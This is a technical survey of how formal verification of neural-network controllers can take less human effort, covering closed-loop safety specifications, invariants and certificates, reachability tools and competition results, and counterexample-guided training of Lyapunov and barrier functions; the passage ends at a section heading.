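# Reducing the human effort of formally verifying neural-network controllers

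## What has to be proved, and what people do by hand

A neural-network controller is a trained network that takes in measurements of a physical system and outputs a control action, such as a steering command or a drug dose. Engineers like these controllers because they can learn a complicated control strategy and still run fast enough to act in real time. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) mentions uses ranging from cooling towers at CERN to systems that advise pilots.

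Testing a controller covers only the situations that somebody thought to try. Formal verification aims to prove mathematically that the system stays safe in every situation its model allows. Falsification, by contrast, is an automated search for a single situation in which the system fails. It is good at finding bugs, but as Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, a search that finds no failure does not guarantee that the system is safe. Proofs do give guarantees, but they require a lot of expert labour.

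### The control loop and what "safe" means

Engineers call the physical system under control the plant, whether it is a car, an aircraft or a patient's bloodstream. Controller and plant together form a closed loop. The controller's action changes the plant, the changed plant produces new measurements, and these go back into the controller. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, write one turn of the loop as

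*next state = x + (F(x) + B·u(x) + ε)·δ*

Here *x* is the current state, a list of numbers such as position and speed. *F* describes how the plant moves by itself, *u(x)* is the network's output, and *B* determines how that output acts on the plant. The term *ε* is a disturbance from a known range, and *δ* is the length of the time step. Once someone also specifies the possible starting states and the unsafe states, the safety question is exactly whether any allowed start, under any allowed disturbances, can lead to an unsafe state.

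A specification states precisely what the system, or one part of it, must do. Tran, Xiang and Johnson (2020), in *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems*, point out that a specification for a network by itself usually constrains the network's outputs, while one for a closed loop constrains the states of the plant. For example, a network can obey the output specification "never command more than full braking" and still violate the closed-loop specification "never hit the car in front", because a crash also depends on distances, speeds and timing.

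Guarantees also differ in how long they last. A bounded-time guarantee covers a fixed number of seconds or steps, and an unbounded-time guarantee covers the system for as long as it runs. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) motivate the stronger, unbounded kind by noting that the safety of an adaptive cruise control must not depend on how long the trip is. Tools that give bounded-time guarantees typically approximate the reachable set, which is all the states the system can enter from its starting states, by computing a somewhat larger set that contains it. According to Daggitt and colleagues, such tools rarely cover more than a few hundred time steps.

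A computer cannot simulate infinitely many steps, so unbounded-time proofs usually rest on an invariant, a condition on the state that stays true once it is true. The proof must show that every starting state satisfies the condition, that no single step can break it, and that no state satisfying it is unsafe. By induction, the system is then safe forever, even though the proof involves only one step. Control engineers often express the same idea through a certificate, a function of the state that satisfies inequalities implying safety or stability. For example, a barrier certificate separates the states the system can enter from the unsafe ones, and a Lyapunov function shows that the system settles down, as a ball does when it loses energy and comes to rest at the bottom of a bowl.

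### A car in a crosswind

In *The Use of a Formal Simulator to Verify a Simple Real Time Control Program*, Boyer, Green and Moore (1990) gave a machine-made proof that a short control program always keeps a vehicle within three units of a straight course in a varying crosswind.

Daggitt and colleagues put a neural network in the program's place. Their requirement is that if the wind speed shifts by no more than 1 per time step, and the sensor is never off by more than 0.25, the car never leaves the road. The road is 6 units wide in the fuller description that Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024) give in *Vehicle*, so the car's distance from the centre line must stay within 3. Four equations describe a step, with a dash marking each new value:

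- wind: *w′ = w + a*, where the shift *a* lies between −1 and 1
- position: *p′ = p + v + w′*
- sensor reading: *s′ = p′ + e*, where the error *e* lies between −0.25 and 0.25
- sideways velocity: *v′ = v + N(s′, s)*

The network *N* takes only the current and previous sensor readings, neither of which measures the wind, and outputs a change in the car's sideways velocity. The model limits only how fast the wind changes, so wind speed can grow without bound, and checking a finite list of wind speeds cannot settle the question.

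The system has three layers: the world, the ordinary software and the network. The world consists of the wind, the car's motion and the sensor's error. The software calls the network at fixed intervals, passes it the two readings and adds its output to the velocity. The network is the function *N*. People can reason symbolically about the world and the software because position and velocity are meaningful quantities and the rules of algebra apply to them.

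When people prove something about a program, they normally split it into parts, prove a small fact about each part and combine the facts. A trained network has no parts that such facts could describe. Daggitt and colleagues call it "sub-symbolic", meaning that what it has learned is stored in numerical weights, none of which stands for the wind or the edge of the road. Even the inputs lose their units. In the *Vehicle* version of the car, the software rescales readings from between −4 and 4 to between 0 and 1, so a reading of 3.25 becomes 0.90625.

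The problem is worse for larger networks. According to the same paper, the largest network anyone had verified purely inside a theorem prover had a few hundred neurons, while specialised tools had handled networks with millions.

The way out is to ask for only one fact about the network. This is the network contract, the input-output property that the network must have for the proof about the whole system to hold. For the car it is

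*|N(s′, s) + 2s′ − s| < 1.25 whenever |s′| ≤ 3.25 and |s| ≤ 3.25*

The limit of 3.25 is half the road's width plus the largest sensor error. The inequality means that the network's output must differ by less than 1.25 from the ideal output, −*s′* − (*s′* − *s*), which cancels the car's present offset and its latest sideways movement. A person can then prove by induction over time steps that *any* function with this property keeps the car on the road, and leave a tool to prove that the trained network has it.

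### The software that does the checking

A network verifier does that last job. It takes a trained network, a range of inputs and a condition on the outputs. In the field's yearly contest, the outcomes that count are a proof that the condition holds or a counterexample, a concrete input that breaks it (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). A tool may also answer "unknown" or run out of time, and then the user still doesn't know whether the condition holds.

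The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, starts with bound propagation, which computes upper and lower bounds layer by layer through to the network's output. If these bounds place the car's expression within 1.25 of zero, the proof is finished. If they are too loose, as they often are, the tool splits the problem. Akinwande and colleagues explain that it can either divide the input range or treat separately the cases in which a neuron is active and inactive. It then bounds each piece and repeats this process, called branch and bound, until it has proved every piece or found a counterexample.

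A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver is more general. It decides whether any values of the variables make a logical formula true, where the formula may contain arithmetic. To prove a claim, the user asks the solver to find a violation. In the crosswind problem, the user might ask whether any state that satisfies the invariant can, after a wind shift between −1 and 1, lead to a next state that breaks it. An answer of "no" proves the step, and a "yes" comes with the state and wind shift that cause the violation. Reluplex, an early network verifier, was an SMT solver with extra rules for the network's neurons. Like network verifiers, SMT solvers sometimes stop without an answer, and they are especially slow on formulas that multiply variables together.

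A theorem prover, such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, checks every step of a proof and helps a person to build it. It can handle statements that the automatic tools cannot, including inductions over endless time, but usually someone must guide it. For controllers the most specialised prover is KeYmaera X. It works in differential dynamic logic (dL), a logic for programs that mix discrete decisions with differential equations. Teuber and colleagues write the typical safety claim in this form:

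*start → [(controller; plant)\*] safe*

The star means "repeat any number of times", and the square brackets mean "after every possible run". The formula means that if the system starts in an allowed state, it is safe however many times the controller acts and the plant responds. In the cruise-control example, "safe" means a positive distance to the car in front. KeYmaera X can often prove such claims even when the solution to the plant's differential equations can't be written as a formula.

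### The work left to people

Somebody first has to choose equations to model the plant, and a proof is only as reliable as those equations are accurate. Daggitt and colleagues model the car in discrete steps for simplicity, though they concede that differential equations would describe it better. In their second example, a device that doses the antibiotic vancomycin, they treat the whole body as a single volume of blood. Their formula for repeated doses overestimates the drug's concentration. That error is harmless when the aim is to stay below a dangerous level, but a person has to recognize this.

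The next step, writing the specification, is difficult. For *Toward Practical Deductive Verification*, Brugger, Denis and Müller (2025) interviewed 30 people who verify systems with theorem provers and SMT-based tools. Most of their projects concerned ordinary software, such as cryptography and systems code, so the findings apply to controllers only by analogy. Interviewees described the difficulty of expressing what someone intends in formal language, and of making a specification strong enough to be worth proving yet weak enough to be provable. Neural-network controllers are harder still because they need two specifications, one for the whole system and one for the network. Anyone can understand the system specification, "the car never leaves the road", but a person has to work out the network contract, with its 2*s′* − *s* and its 1.25, from the physics.

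Finding the invariant or certificate is often the creative part. A tutorial by Imandra, a company whose theorem prover has the same name, goes through the 1990 version of the crosswind problem, in which all quantities are whole numbers. A person wrote the invariant by hand as a list of 13 "good" combinations of the vehicle's position with the sum of wind speed and vehicle velocity, for instance position 1 with sum −2. The list relies on the person's observation that only the *sum* of wind and velocity matters, which reduces infinitely many situations to 13. The prover then proves that one step from a good state always leads to another good state, and extends this to wind histories of any length.

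Even after an invariant has been found, people do some of the proof steps by hand. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) gives an example for a self-driving vehicle controller. An automatic command in KeYmaera X proved most parts of the invariant once the user had split the problem into enough cases. Two parts needed further splits on the sign of one variable, and then some algebra.

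Sometimes the hard part is choosing the right rule. *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2026) describes a predator-prey model in which the usual rule for differential equations does not immediately apply. A rarer rule turns the same step into plain algebra, which an SMT solver can finish. Choosing that rule has been the expert's job. Another of the paper's examples, a nuclear plant's coolant system, took an expert three days to prove by hand.

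Automatic tools can also need people to tune them. In the network-verifier contest, developers supply the settings for their own tools, and the team behind the verifier NNV also picks its method to suit each set of problems. Ladner and colleagues also include a deliberately plain entry called SuperSimple, which its developer built partly to show what a non-expert can get without elaborate configuration. The makers of NeuralSAT say their tool runs on the contest's problems with no tuning. SMT solvers need a different kind of manual work. Several of the practitioners whom Brugger and colleagues interviewed spend time hiding irrelevant facts from the solver so that it does not get stuck.

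When the network changes, some of the work has to be redone, because a proof about one set of weights doesn't apply to another. The Vehicle tool, which Daggitt and colleagues built to connect network verifiers with theorem provers, stores a digital fingerprint of the network file so that the overall proof fails if someone retrains the network without verifying it again. How much has to be redone depends on how the proof is built. If the proof uses only the network's contract, a new network requires a new run of the verifier, but the proof about the physics doesn't change. Software updates can also undo work. The Autoware proofs had to start from scratch because the older proofs they followed relied on commands that recent releases of KeYmaera X no longer contain.

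Finally, someone must make the case to a certifier, the authority that decides whether an aircraft or a medical device may go into use. Besides the proof, the certifier needs to know what the theorem assumes, why the model fits the real machine, and which software is trusted without being checked. In the crosswind proof, for example, the theorem prover accepts the network verifier's result without checking it. About half of the practitioners in Brugger and colleagues' study found it hard to discuss verification with people outside the field.

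Researchers differ on which of these tasks to remove first. Some want to analyse the whole loop automatically, so that nobody has to find an invariant or write proof steps. Others train the controller together with its certificate, so that the computer searches for the certificate. A third group proves the required properties of the physical system once and reuses the result, so that retraining the network takes little extra effort. Others would leave the network unproved and verify only a monitor, a small program that checks each action while the system runs and replaces unsafe ones with a fallback. The newest proposal keeps the theorem prover and has language models write the proofs. Engineers can combine these approaches. For instance, a language model might help with the proof about the physical system, and a network verifier could then check each new network against the resulting contract.

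## Automatic analysis of the whole control loop

The most direct way to save human effort is to give the whole problem to a program. The user supplies the plant's equations, the trained network and the specification. The program computes an enclosure, a somewhat larger set that is certain to contain the reachable set, and checks whether it includes any unsafe states. This is called reachability analysis. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) describes the forward version, which starts from the initial states, as a dominant approach for neural-network controllers.

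If the enclosure contains no unsafe states, the system is safe for the time covered. If it contains some, the tool can't determine whether the real system could reach any of them or whether they all lie in the surplus, so it returns "unknown".

### One control period

A digital controller usually reads the state, computes an action and holds it until the next reading, perhaps a tenth of a second later, while the plant keeps moving. For each such period, the analysis tool first bounds the network's possible outputs and then bounds the plant's possible motion under those outputs. DiffReach, the tool Shen and Chou (2026) present in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, works this way.

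In a toy example, a position *x* changes at speed *u*. Once a second, the network computes *u = −0.5x*, so *next x = x + u*. The starting position lies anywhere between −1 and 1.

One way to enclose a network's output is with a zonotope, a set written as a centre plus multiples of symbols that each range from −1 to 1. The starting set is *x = z*, with *z* between −1 and 1. The linear parts of a network stretch, rotate and shift a zonotope without error. The neurons are harder to handle, including the common ReLU, which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so its graph has a kink at zero. For the input *z*, the tool covers this graph with a straight band, *0.5z + 0.25 ± 0.25*, and introduces a new symbol for the ±0.25.

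Bound propagation can do the same job. Several of these tools use a variant called CROWN, which gives upper and lower bounds as linear functions of the network's inputs. CROWN computes these bounds backward from the output. Shen and Chou explain that this often makes them much tighter, because the approximation at each neuron takes the later layers into account.

Many tools use a Taylor model to describe the plant's motion. *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers* (Le, McCandless and colleagues, 2026) defines a Taylor model as a polynomial that approximates a function, together with an interval that contains the worst error. In the toy system, the position *t* seconds after the first reading is exactly *z − 0.5zt*, so the error is zero. Most plants have no such formula, so the tool has to construct the polynomial and then justify the error interval.

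Suppose the plant obeys *dx/dt = −x*, starts at some *z* between −1 and 1, and moves for 0.1 seconds. The tool first treats *x* as constant at *z*, substitutes this into the equation and integrates, which gives the polynomial *z − zt*. Another round would add a term in *t²*, but suppose the tool stops here and tries an error bound of 0.01. It runs the polynomial and this bound through one more round, which gives a new error of at most 0.006. Because this is within the trial bound, a theorem guarantees that the true motion stays within 0.01 of the polynomial. A trial bound of 0.001 would have given an error of about 0.005, which exceeds the bound, so the tool would have had to try a larger one.

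The enclosure at the end of one period becomes the starting set for the next. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) calls the resulting chain of sets a forward reachable tube. After the last period, the tool compares the tube with the specification.

### Why enclosures grow

The step that combines the network's output with the plant's motion can make the computed range far too wide. In the toy system, *x* lies in [−1, 1] and *u* in [−0.5, 0.5]. A tool that treats the two as independent adds the ranges and gets [−1.5, 1.5]. But *u* always opposes *x*, so the true range is [−0.5, 0.5]. The error compounds with each step, and after ten steps the computed range is about [−58, 58], while the real system is within 0.001 of zero. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) calls this the dependency problem.

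Shared symbols solve the problem in this case. If the tool records *x = z* and *u = −0.5z* with the same *z*, their sum is exactly *0.5z*. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* (Trapiello, Combastel and Zolghadri, 2023) builds its method around keeping such links as sets pass between the network and the plant. DiffReach also keeps the linear links.

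Symbols help only with errors that a tool can express in terms of them. The error interval of a Taylor model has no link to the starting state, so later steps treat it as independent of everything else. Multiplication makes it grow quickly. Under Le and colleagues' rules, multiplying two Taylor models with polynomials that range over [−1, 1] and errors of ±0.1 gives a product with an error of ±0.21.

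The shape of the enclosure also affects how much it overestimates the set. If a square turns by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around it is about 1.4 times as wide. A tool that repeats this step eight times, turning the latest box each time, ends with a box 16 times as wide as the original square, although the square itself is back where it started. Zonotopes can turn with the set, but they take more computation than boxes, and Taylor models usually take more still.

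When the enclosure is too loose, the tool can split the starting set, as a network verifier splits its input range. Splitting the ReLU's input at zero removes its error, because the graph is a straight line on each side. But the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of state variables, so cutting the range of each of six variables in half gives 64 pieces.

### What the tools could prove in 2026

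Developers of these tools compare them every year in a friendly competition, ARCH-COMP, on a shared set of problems. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, present the eighth edition for neural-network controllers. Four tools took part:

- CORA represents sets as polynomial zonotopes, which can have curved boundaries.
- CROWN-Reach combines CROWN for the network with Taylor models for the plant.
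- JuliaReach uses zonotopes for the network and Taylor models for the plant.
- immrax mainly uses intervals and linear bounds. It analyses a controller that reacts continuously instead of once per period, so its results concern slightly different systems.

The 12 benchmarks, unchanged from 2025, cover between 0.4 and 40 seconds of operation. In the cruise-control benchmark, the car in front suddenly brakes, and the tool must prove that for the next 5 seconds the gap stays above 10 plus 1.4 times the following car's speed. All four tools proved this in under 4 seconds of computing time.

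The tools' results differed more on harder problems. The table gives computing times in seconds for a selection of these problems. "Unknown" means the tool failed to prove the property for the full starting set, and a dash means the developers listed no result.

| Benchmark | Time covered | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 5 s | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Unicycle (a simple car model) | 10 s | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 |
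| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 1 s | unknown | 67 | 825 |
| Quadrotor | 5 s | 33 | 3,466 | unknown |
| Spacecraft docking | 40 s | unknown | – | unknown |

The quadrotor has 12 state variables, six of which are uncertain at the start. CORA was about a hundred times faster than CROWN-Reach, which had to split the starting set into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach succeeded only when the starting set was a hundred times narrower in each of the six uncertain variables. On the double pendulum, however, CORA was the only one of the three tools that reached no verdict. So when one tool fails on a problem, another may still solve it.

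The developers of two tools attempted the docking problem, and neither tool could verify it at first. The spacecraft's speed must stay below a limit that falls as it approaches its target. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to this specification, the only nonlinear one in the set, because the plant and controller are fairly simple. CORA's enclosure also grew uncontrollably over time, even though simulated runs looked stable. The small initial margin may also have contributed. At the worst corner of the starting set, the speed is 0.396 and the limit is 0.403, which leaves the enclosure almost no room for error. JuliaReach did prove the property after its developers halved the range of starting velocities.

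CartPole, in which a cart balances a pole, is hard to verify because the controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so ten seconds contain 500 control periods, each of which can add error. CORA verified it in 227 seconds, but only after its developers shrank the starting set to 40% of its size in each of four dimensions, leaving less than 3% of the original volume. CROWN-Reach reached no verdict on a balancing task that appears to be the same benchmark.

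The tools often took less time to show that a controller itself fails. Three tools showed in under 7 seconds that the airplane benchmark's controller violates its specification. CORA first runs random simulations. If one violates the specification, CORA computes an enclosure around that run to rule out numerical error in the simulation.

*ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) covered the same four tools as the previous year's report and added a fifth, NNV. The four returning tools proved and refuted essentially the same properties in both years. The main improvement was in speed, with JuliaReach's time on the double pendulum falling from 40 minutes to 14 after its developers rewrote its Taylor-model libraries.

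### The settings and splits that people still choose

CORA's developers say that it can verify most of the benchmarks fully automatically, but that they fine-tuned its parameters for all of them. JuliaReach's developers chose error tolerances ranging from one billionth for the pendulums to one half for docking, and picked the polynomial degree separately for each problem. For the unicycle, they split the starting set into 3 pieces along one variable and 7 along another, and evaluated the Taylor model at exactly 10 seconds because simulations had shown that the car reaches its goal only at the last moment.

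Teams sometimes had to write new code. VerticalCAS, a collision-avoidance system that advises pilots to climb or descend, switches between nine networks and runs in discrete time. Neither CORA nor JuliaReach supports this combination, so their developers wrote custom algorithms for it. The original specification covers every acceleration the pilot might choose after each piece of advice. The competition let teams fix one acceleration per step, such as the middle value, but a proof under that rule covers fewer situations. The competition also provides specifications as plain text, with no standard format.

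This work is still easier than finding an invariant. If the tool is correct, a bad setting can only lead to an "unknown" or a long wait, not a false proof, and the user can try again. Some of the tuning may also be unnecessary. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande and colleagues compared several tools and first ran CORA with one default configuration for all the benchmarks. Switching to CORA's per-benchmark settings made the enclosures smaller but changed none of its verdicts.

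### Working backward from the goal

Errors build up with every step, so it helps to analyse fewer steps in a row. FABRIC, the method of Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, analyses the first part of the run forward from the starting set and the last part backward from the goal or the unsafe states. The proof succeeds if all the states reached by the forward analysis are known to lead to the goal, or if none of them can lead to an unsafe state.

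In the toy system, each step halves *x*. Suppose *x* must be between −0.1 and 0.1 after four steps. Two forward steps take [−1, 1] to [−0.25, 0.25]. The backward analysis shows that every state in [−0.4, 0.4] reaches the goal two steps later. The forward set lies inside the backward set, so the proof is complete, and neither analysis had to cover more than two steps.

For a goal, the backward set must contain only states that are certain to reach it, so any error must make the set too small. For unsafe states, the set must contain every state that might lead to them, so any error must make it too large. FABRIC computes the large sets by optimisation, finding the lowest and highest value of each state variable from which the next state could lie in the target. These values define a box, and FABRIC repeats the calculation inside it, which usually gives a smaller box. For the small sets, the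 best-performing variant samples points from the large set and keeps those that reach the target. It then fits a box among them and checks the box with a forward analysis.

How FABRIC's speed compares with that of forward analysis depends on how hard the problem is. On the unicycle with the largest of three networks, forward analysis alone took 2,928 seconds. FABRIC took 385 seconds to prove that the car reaches its goal and 409 to prove that it avoids the unsafe states, which is nearly three quarters less in total. On TORA, an easy benchmark in which a cart on a spring must stay within bounds, forward analysis took 2 to 3 seconds and FABRIC was several times slower. On a benchmark about controlling an aircraft's orientation, FABRIC proved avoidance up to 1.75 times faster than forward analysis but took longer to prove that the system reaches its goal. All these comparisons are with one earlier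 forward method and use discrete time.

FABRIC also requires people to make a new choice about how to divide the steps. For the unicycle, the researchers used 47 forward steps and 3 backward steps, and split the forward steps into four runs of 10 and one of 7. They leave automating this choice to future work.

### Branch and bound over the whole loop

CLIPPER, the tool from *Closing the Loop*, is designed to address the hand-chosen splits. It treats all the time steps as one calculation, as if the network and the plant were layers of a single, very deep network. To do this, Akinwande and colleagues convert the plant's nonlinear equations into the same kind of linear bounds that network verifiers use.

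CLIPPER first works forward one step at a time, drawing a box around the states after each. This is fast but loses the links between steps. Where the check fails, the tool bounds the later state directly as a function of the starting state and the disturbances, which keeps those links. If the result is still too loose, it splits the problem. It estimates which split would improve the bound most, and can divide the set of states at an intermediate time as well as at the start. In a test that allowed 96 pieces, splitting at intermediate times gave final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the starting set, but took somewhat more computing time.

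On 12 problems from the 2025 competition, converted to discrete time, CLIPPER solved 10, CORA 8 and immrax 7. Four of the 12 specifications don't hold in the discrete version, and for those "solved" means only that the tool computed a reachable set. CLIPPER proved six of the eight that do hold. None of the six tools in the comparison proved the other two, the quadrotor and docking, although CORA had proved the quadrotor in continuous time.

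CLIPPER was often much faster than CORA, taking 0.5 seconds on cruise control compared with CORA's 60. But CLIPPER outputs its sets as axis-aligned boxes, which grow when a set rotates. This probably explains why CORA was about six times faster on the unicycle problem, where the set rotates as the car turns. The researchers also gave CLIPPER an initial split of the car's heading for that problem, so the analysis still required some manual choice.

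CLIPPER can split individual neurons as well as sets of states, but it never split a neuron on these benchmarks. Most of the looseness came from the plant's equations, and only 7 of the unicycle network's 500 neurons could switch between active and inactive in the first pass. A better network verifier alone would therefore help little with small controllers like these.

### Proofs that last for seconds

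The main objection to all these methods is that their guarantees hold only for a bounded time, whereas a cruise control has to stay safe for the whole trip.

Many manoeuvres last a limited time, so a proof that covers the whole manoeuvre may be enough. A docking approach ends when the spacecraft arrives, and a mid-air encounter ends when the aircraft have passed each other. However, the tools cannot always produce such a proof. The docking benchmark lasts only 40 seconds, yet it is the one that neither competing tool could prove.

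The manoeuvre must also begin inside the starting set, which is often small. The cruise-control proof covers only starting speeds of 32 to 32.2 for the front car and 30 to 30.2 for the following car. Covering a range of 20 units for each car in slices of that width would take 10,000 runs. At JuliaReach's half second per run, that would take less than an hour and a half. With six or twelve uncertain variables, the same strategy would require far too many runs to be practical.

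A bounded analysis can sometimes support an unbounded guarantee. In the toy system, every state in [−1, 1] moves to a state in [−0.5, 0.5]. Since this lies inside the starting set, the same argument applies again, and the system stays in [−1, 1] forever. In general, if the enclosure at some later reading lies inside the starting set, and the system was safe until then, it remains safe for as long as its equations hold. The starting set serves as an invariant, but someone has to choose one to which the system returns, and the enclosure must be tight enough to show that it does.

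Another option is to repeat the analysis while the system runs. Shen and Chou made DiffReach fast enough for a robot to compute new reachable sets each time it replans, and tested it on quadrotor flight and on pushing objects, including on real hardware. But these sets cover only the current plan, so safety over a long run also depends on the robot always finding another safe plan before the current one ends.

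## Training a controller together with its certificate

Reachability tools start from a finished controller. Researchers who train the controller and its certificate together want training to produce the proof, so that nobody has to look for an invariant afterwards. When this works, the guarantee covers unbounded time.

### The inequalities

A Lyapunov function *V* gives each state a number, which is zero at the target state, is positive everywhere else and must fall as the system moves. For a system that moves in steps, *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, a tutorial, uses the condition

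*V(next x) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x)*

where *κ* is a number between 0 and 1. If *κ* is 0.1, *V* loses at least a tenth of its value at every step, and after 50 steps about 0.5% of it remains at most. For a plant that moves continuously, the condition becomes *dV/dt ≤ −κV*.

The inequality only has to hold in some region around the target, usually all the states where *V* is below a chosen level. A system that starts in this region can't leave it, because *V* would have to rise to that level, and under the inequality *V* can only fall. This guarantee covers any number of steps, as long as the model describes the system accurately.

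As an example, take the plant *dx/dt = x + u*. Without control, *x* runs away from zero. Suppose that a network should output *−2x* but misses by an error *e* of at most 0.1 in size. The closed loop is then *dx/dt = −x + e*. With *V = x²*,

*dV/dt = 2x·(−x + e) ≤ −2|x|·(|x| − 0.1)*

This is negative whenever |*x*| exceeds 0.1. At *x = 0.5* and *x = −0.5*, *V* falls at a rate of at least 0.4, so a system that starts in [−0.5, 0.5] never leaves that interval. When *x* is within 0.1 of zero, the error can push it outward, so the proof shows that *x* ends up near zero but not that it reaches zero.

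A barrier function *h* proves safety without requiring the system to settle anywhere. It is negative in every unsafe state, and wherever it is zero or positive it must satisfy

*dh/dt ≥ −α·h*

for some positive *α*. The closer *h* gets to zero, the more slowly it may fall, and at zero it may not fall at all. In the example, *h = 0.25 − x²* is a barrier function for the interval [−0.5, 0.5]. With *α = 1*, the sum *dh/dt + h* is at least *x² − 0.2|x| + 0.25*, which is never below 0.24.

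A *control* barrier function only requires that in each state at least one allowed action satisfies the inequality. It proves that safe control is possible, but the actual controller still has to pick such an action.

### Learning from violations

According to *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026), Chang and colleagues popularised the idea of learning a controller and its Lyapunov function together. They paired a small network for *V* with a program that searches for violations. Many later methods use the same loop, known as counterexample-guided training:

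1. Train the controller and *V* on a sample of states until *V* falls at each of them.
2. Search for a state where the inequality fails.
3. Add that state to the training data and train again.
4. When the search finds nothing more, ask a verifier to prove the inequality for all states in the region.

In the toy plant, suppose the controller is *u = −kx* and training starts with *k = 0.5*. Then *dV/dt = 2(1 − k)x²*, so *V* rises at a rate of 0.25 when *x = 0.5*. The search finds this state, and training on it increases *k*. Once *k* is above 1, *V* falls everywhere except at *x = 0*. A real controller has thousands of weights, and a change that repairs one violation can create another.

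*Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (Ledesma Martin and Pauli, 2026) reduces what the loop has to learn. In one of its designs, *V(x)* is half the squared distance between *G(x)* and *G(0)*, where *G* is a network whose structure guarantees that different inputs give different outputs. *V* is therefore zero at the target and positive elsewhere, whatever the weights are, so only the requirement that *V* falls has to be trained for and verified.

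The search for violations starts from random states and repeatedly moves each one in the direction that makes the violation worse. This takes little computation but can miss violations, so a separate verifier makes the final check. It divides the region into cells and computes an upper bound on the change in *V* over one step from each cell. If every bound is negative, the proof is complete. Otherwise, training continues with new counterexamples.

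Even if *V* falls throughout a box, the system could still step out of the box through a corner. Ledesma Martin and Pauli therefore find the lowest value of *V* in the surrounding ring that the system can reach in one step. Any run that starts inside the box with *V* below this value can't enter the ring, so it stays in the box. They then try to verify larger boxes, ring by ring, without retraining.

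### Proving the inequality for every state

The network verifier α,β-CROWN can also check certificates. The user writes the plant, the controller and *V* as one program in the machine-learning library PyTorch. The tool breaks this program into elementary operations, such as additions, sines and ReLUs, and bounds the final expression over a box of states. For a continuous plant, the expression includes the slope of *V*, so the tool extends the program with the operations that compute the slope and bounds them in the same way.

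The tool works on boxes, but the region where *V* is below the chosen level is usually curved. Requiring *V* to fall everywhere in the surrounding box would often reject a valid certificate. The tutorial instead requires that, for each state in the box, either *V* is at or above that level, or *V* falls by enough and the next state is still in the box. The tool can finish with a piece of the box as soon as it proves either alternative there.

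α,β-CROWN searches for a counterexample before it starts its usual branch and bound. For each split, it can choose the variable whose range, multiplied by its effect on the bound, is largest. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of pieces at once.

The toy system shows why splitting the interval helps. The aim is to prove that *−2x² + 2xe* is negative for *x* between 0.2 and 0.5. The simplest method bounds each term separately, the first by −0.08 and the second by 0.1. The sum is then at most 0.02, which is not enough to prove it negative. Splitting at 0.35 gives a bound of −0.08 + 0.07 = −0.01 on the left piece and −0.245 + 0.1 = −0.145 on the right. Both bounds are negative, so the proof succeeds, and by symmetry it also covers negative *x*. Every run that starts in [−0.5, 0.5] therefore enters [−0.2, 0.2] and stays there.

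The proof leaves out the states closest to the target. Even with a perfect controller, *V* and the speed at which it falls both shrink to zero there, so bounds that are even slightly loose can't show that *V* is falling. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) excludes a small region where *V* is below a low level, and proves that the system enters this region and never leaves it. That is usually enough in practice, though it doesn't prove that the system settles exactly at the target.

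*Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) describes a way to close this gap for a magnetically levitated iron ball. An SMT solver checks the inequalities over the larger region. Near the target, the researchers replace the equations with a linear approximation and use a standard calculation to show that, under this approximation, the ball returns to the target.

### Linear bounds against SMT solvers

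The iron-ball study used dReal, a solver for formulas with nonlinear functions of real numbers. It was long a standard choice for certificates, but it is slow when the formula contains a sizeable network. On the continuous-time systems that Li and colleagues verified, their extension of α,β-CROWN was between 40 and 10,000 times faster than dReal.

Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison for barrier functions in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*. Their method bounds the barrier network, its gradient and the plant's equations above and below by linear functions. It divides the state space into triangles, or their equivalents in higher dimensions, and splits those where the bounds are inconclusive. The method uses linear functions because their lowest value over a triangle is always at a corner.

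The tests covered six barrier networks on systems with two to four state variables and ran on a desktop computer with a 6 GB graphics card. The linear bounds proved all six valid. The table lists the number of neurons in each hidden layer, and "n/a" marks cases with no dReal time to compare.

| Barrier network | Linear bounds | Regions examined | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1.7 s | 1,432 | 635 s |
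| 64, 64 | 5.8 s | 3,554 | 1,820 s |
| 64, 64 | 25 s | 25,446 | timeout |
| 128, 256, 128 | 145 s | 9,142 | timeout |
| 64, 64, 8 | 5.9 s | 4,608 | n/a |
| 64, 64 | 2,147 s | 3,026,098 | n/a |

Where both methods finished, the linear bounds were more than 300 times faster. Network size only partly determines the time taken. Four networks have the same two layers of 64 neurons, yet their times range from under 2 seconds to 36 minutes. The slowest of these needed three million regions, many more than the largest network did. The plant and the shape of the safe region evidently also have a large effect on the time.

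The networks in the table are barrier functions, and none of the six systems contains a neural-network controller. Verifying a closed loop with both a neural-network controller and a neural barrier function would require bounding two networks at once.

Switching from dReal to α,β-CROWN takes little work because α,β-CROWN has an interface that accepts dReal's commands. A user can often keep an existing script and change only the line that loads the solver.

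### Controllers that are easier to verify
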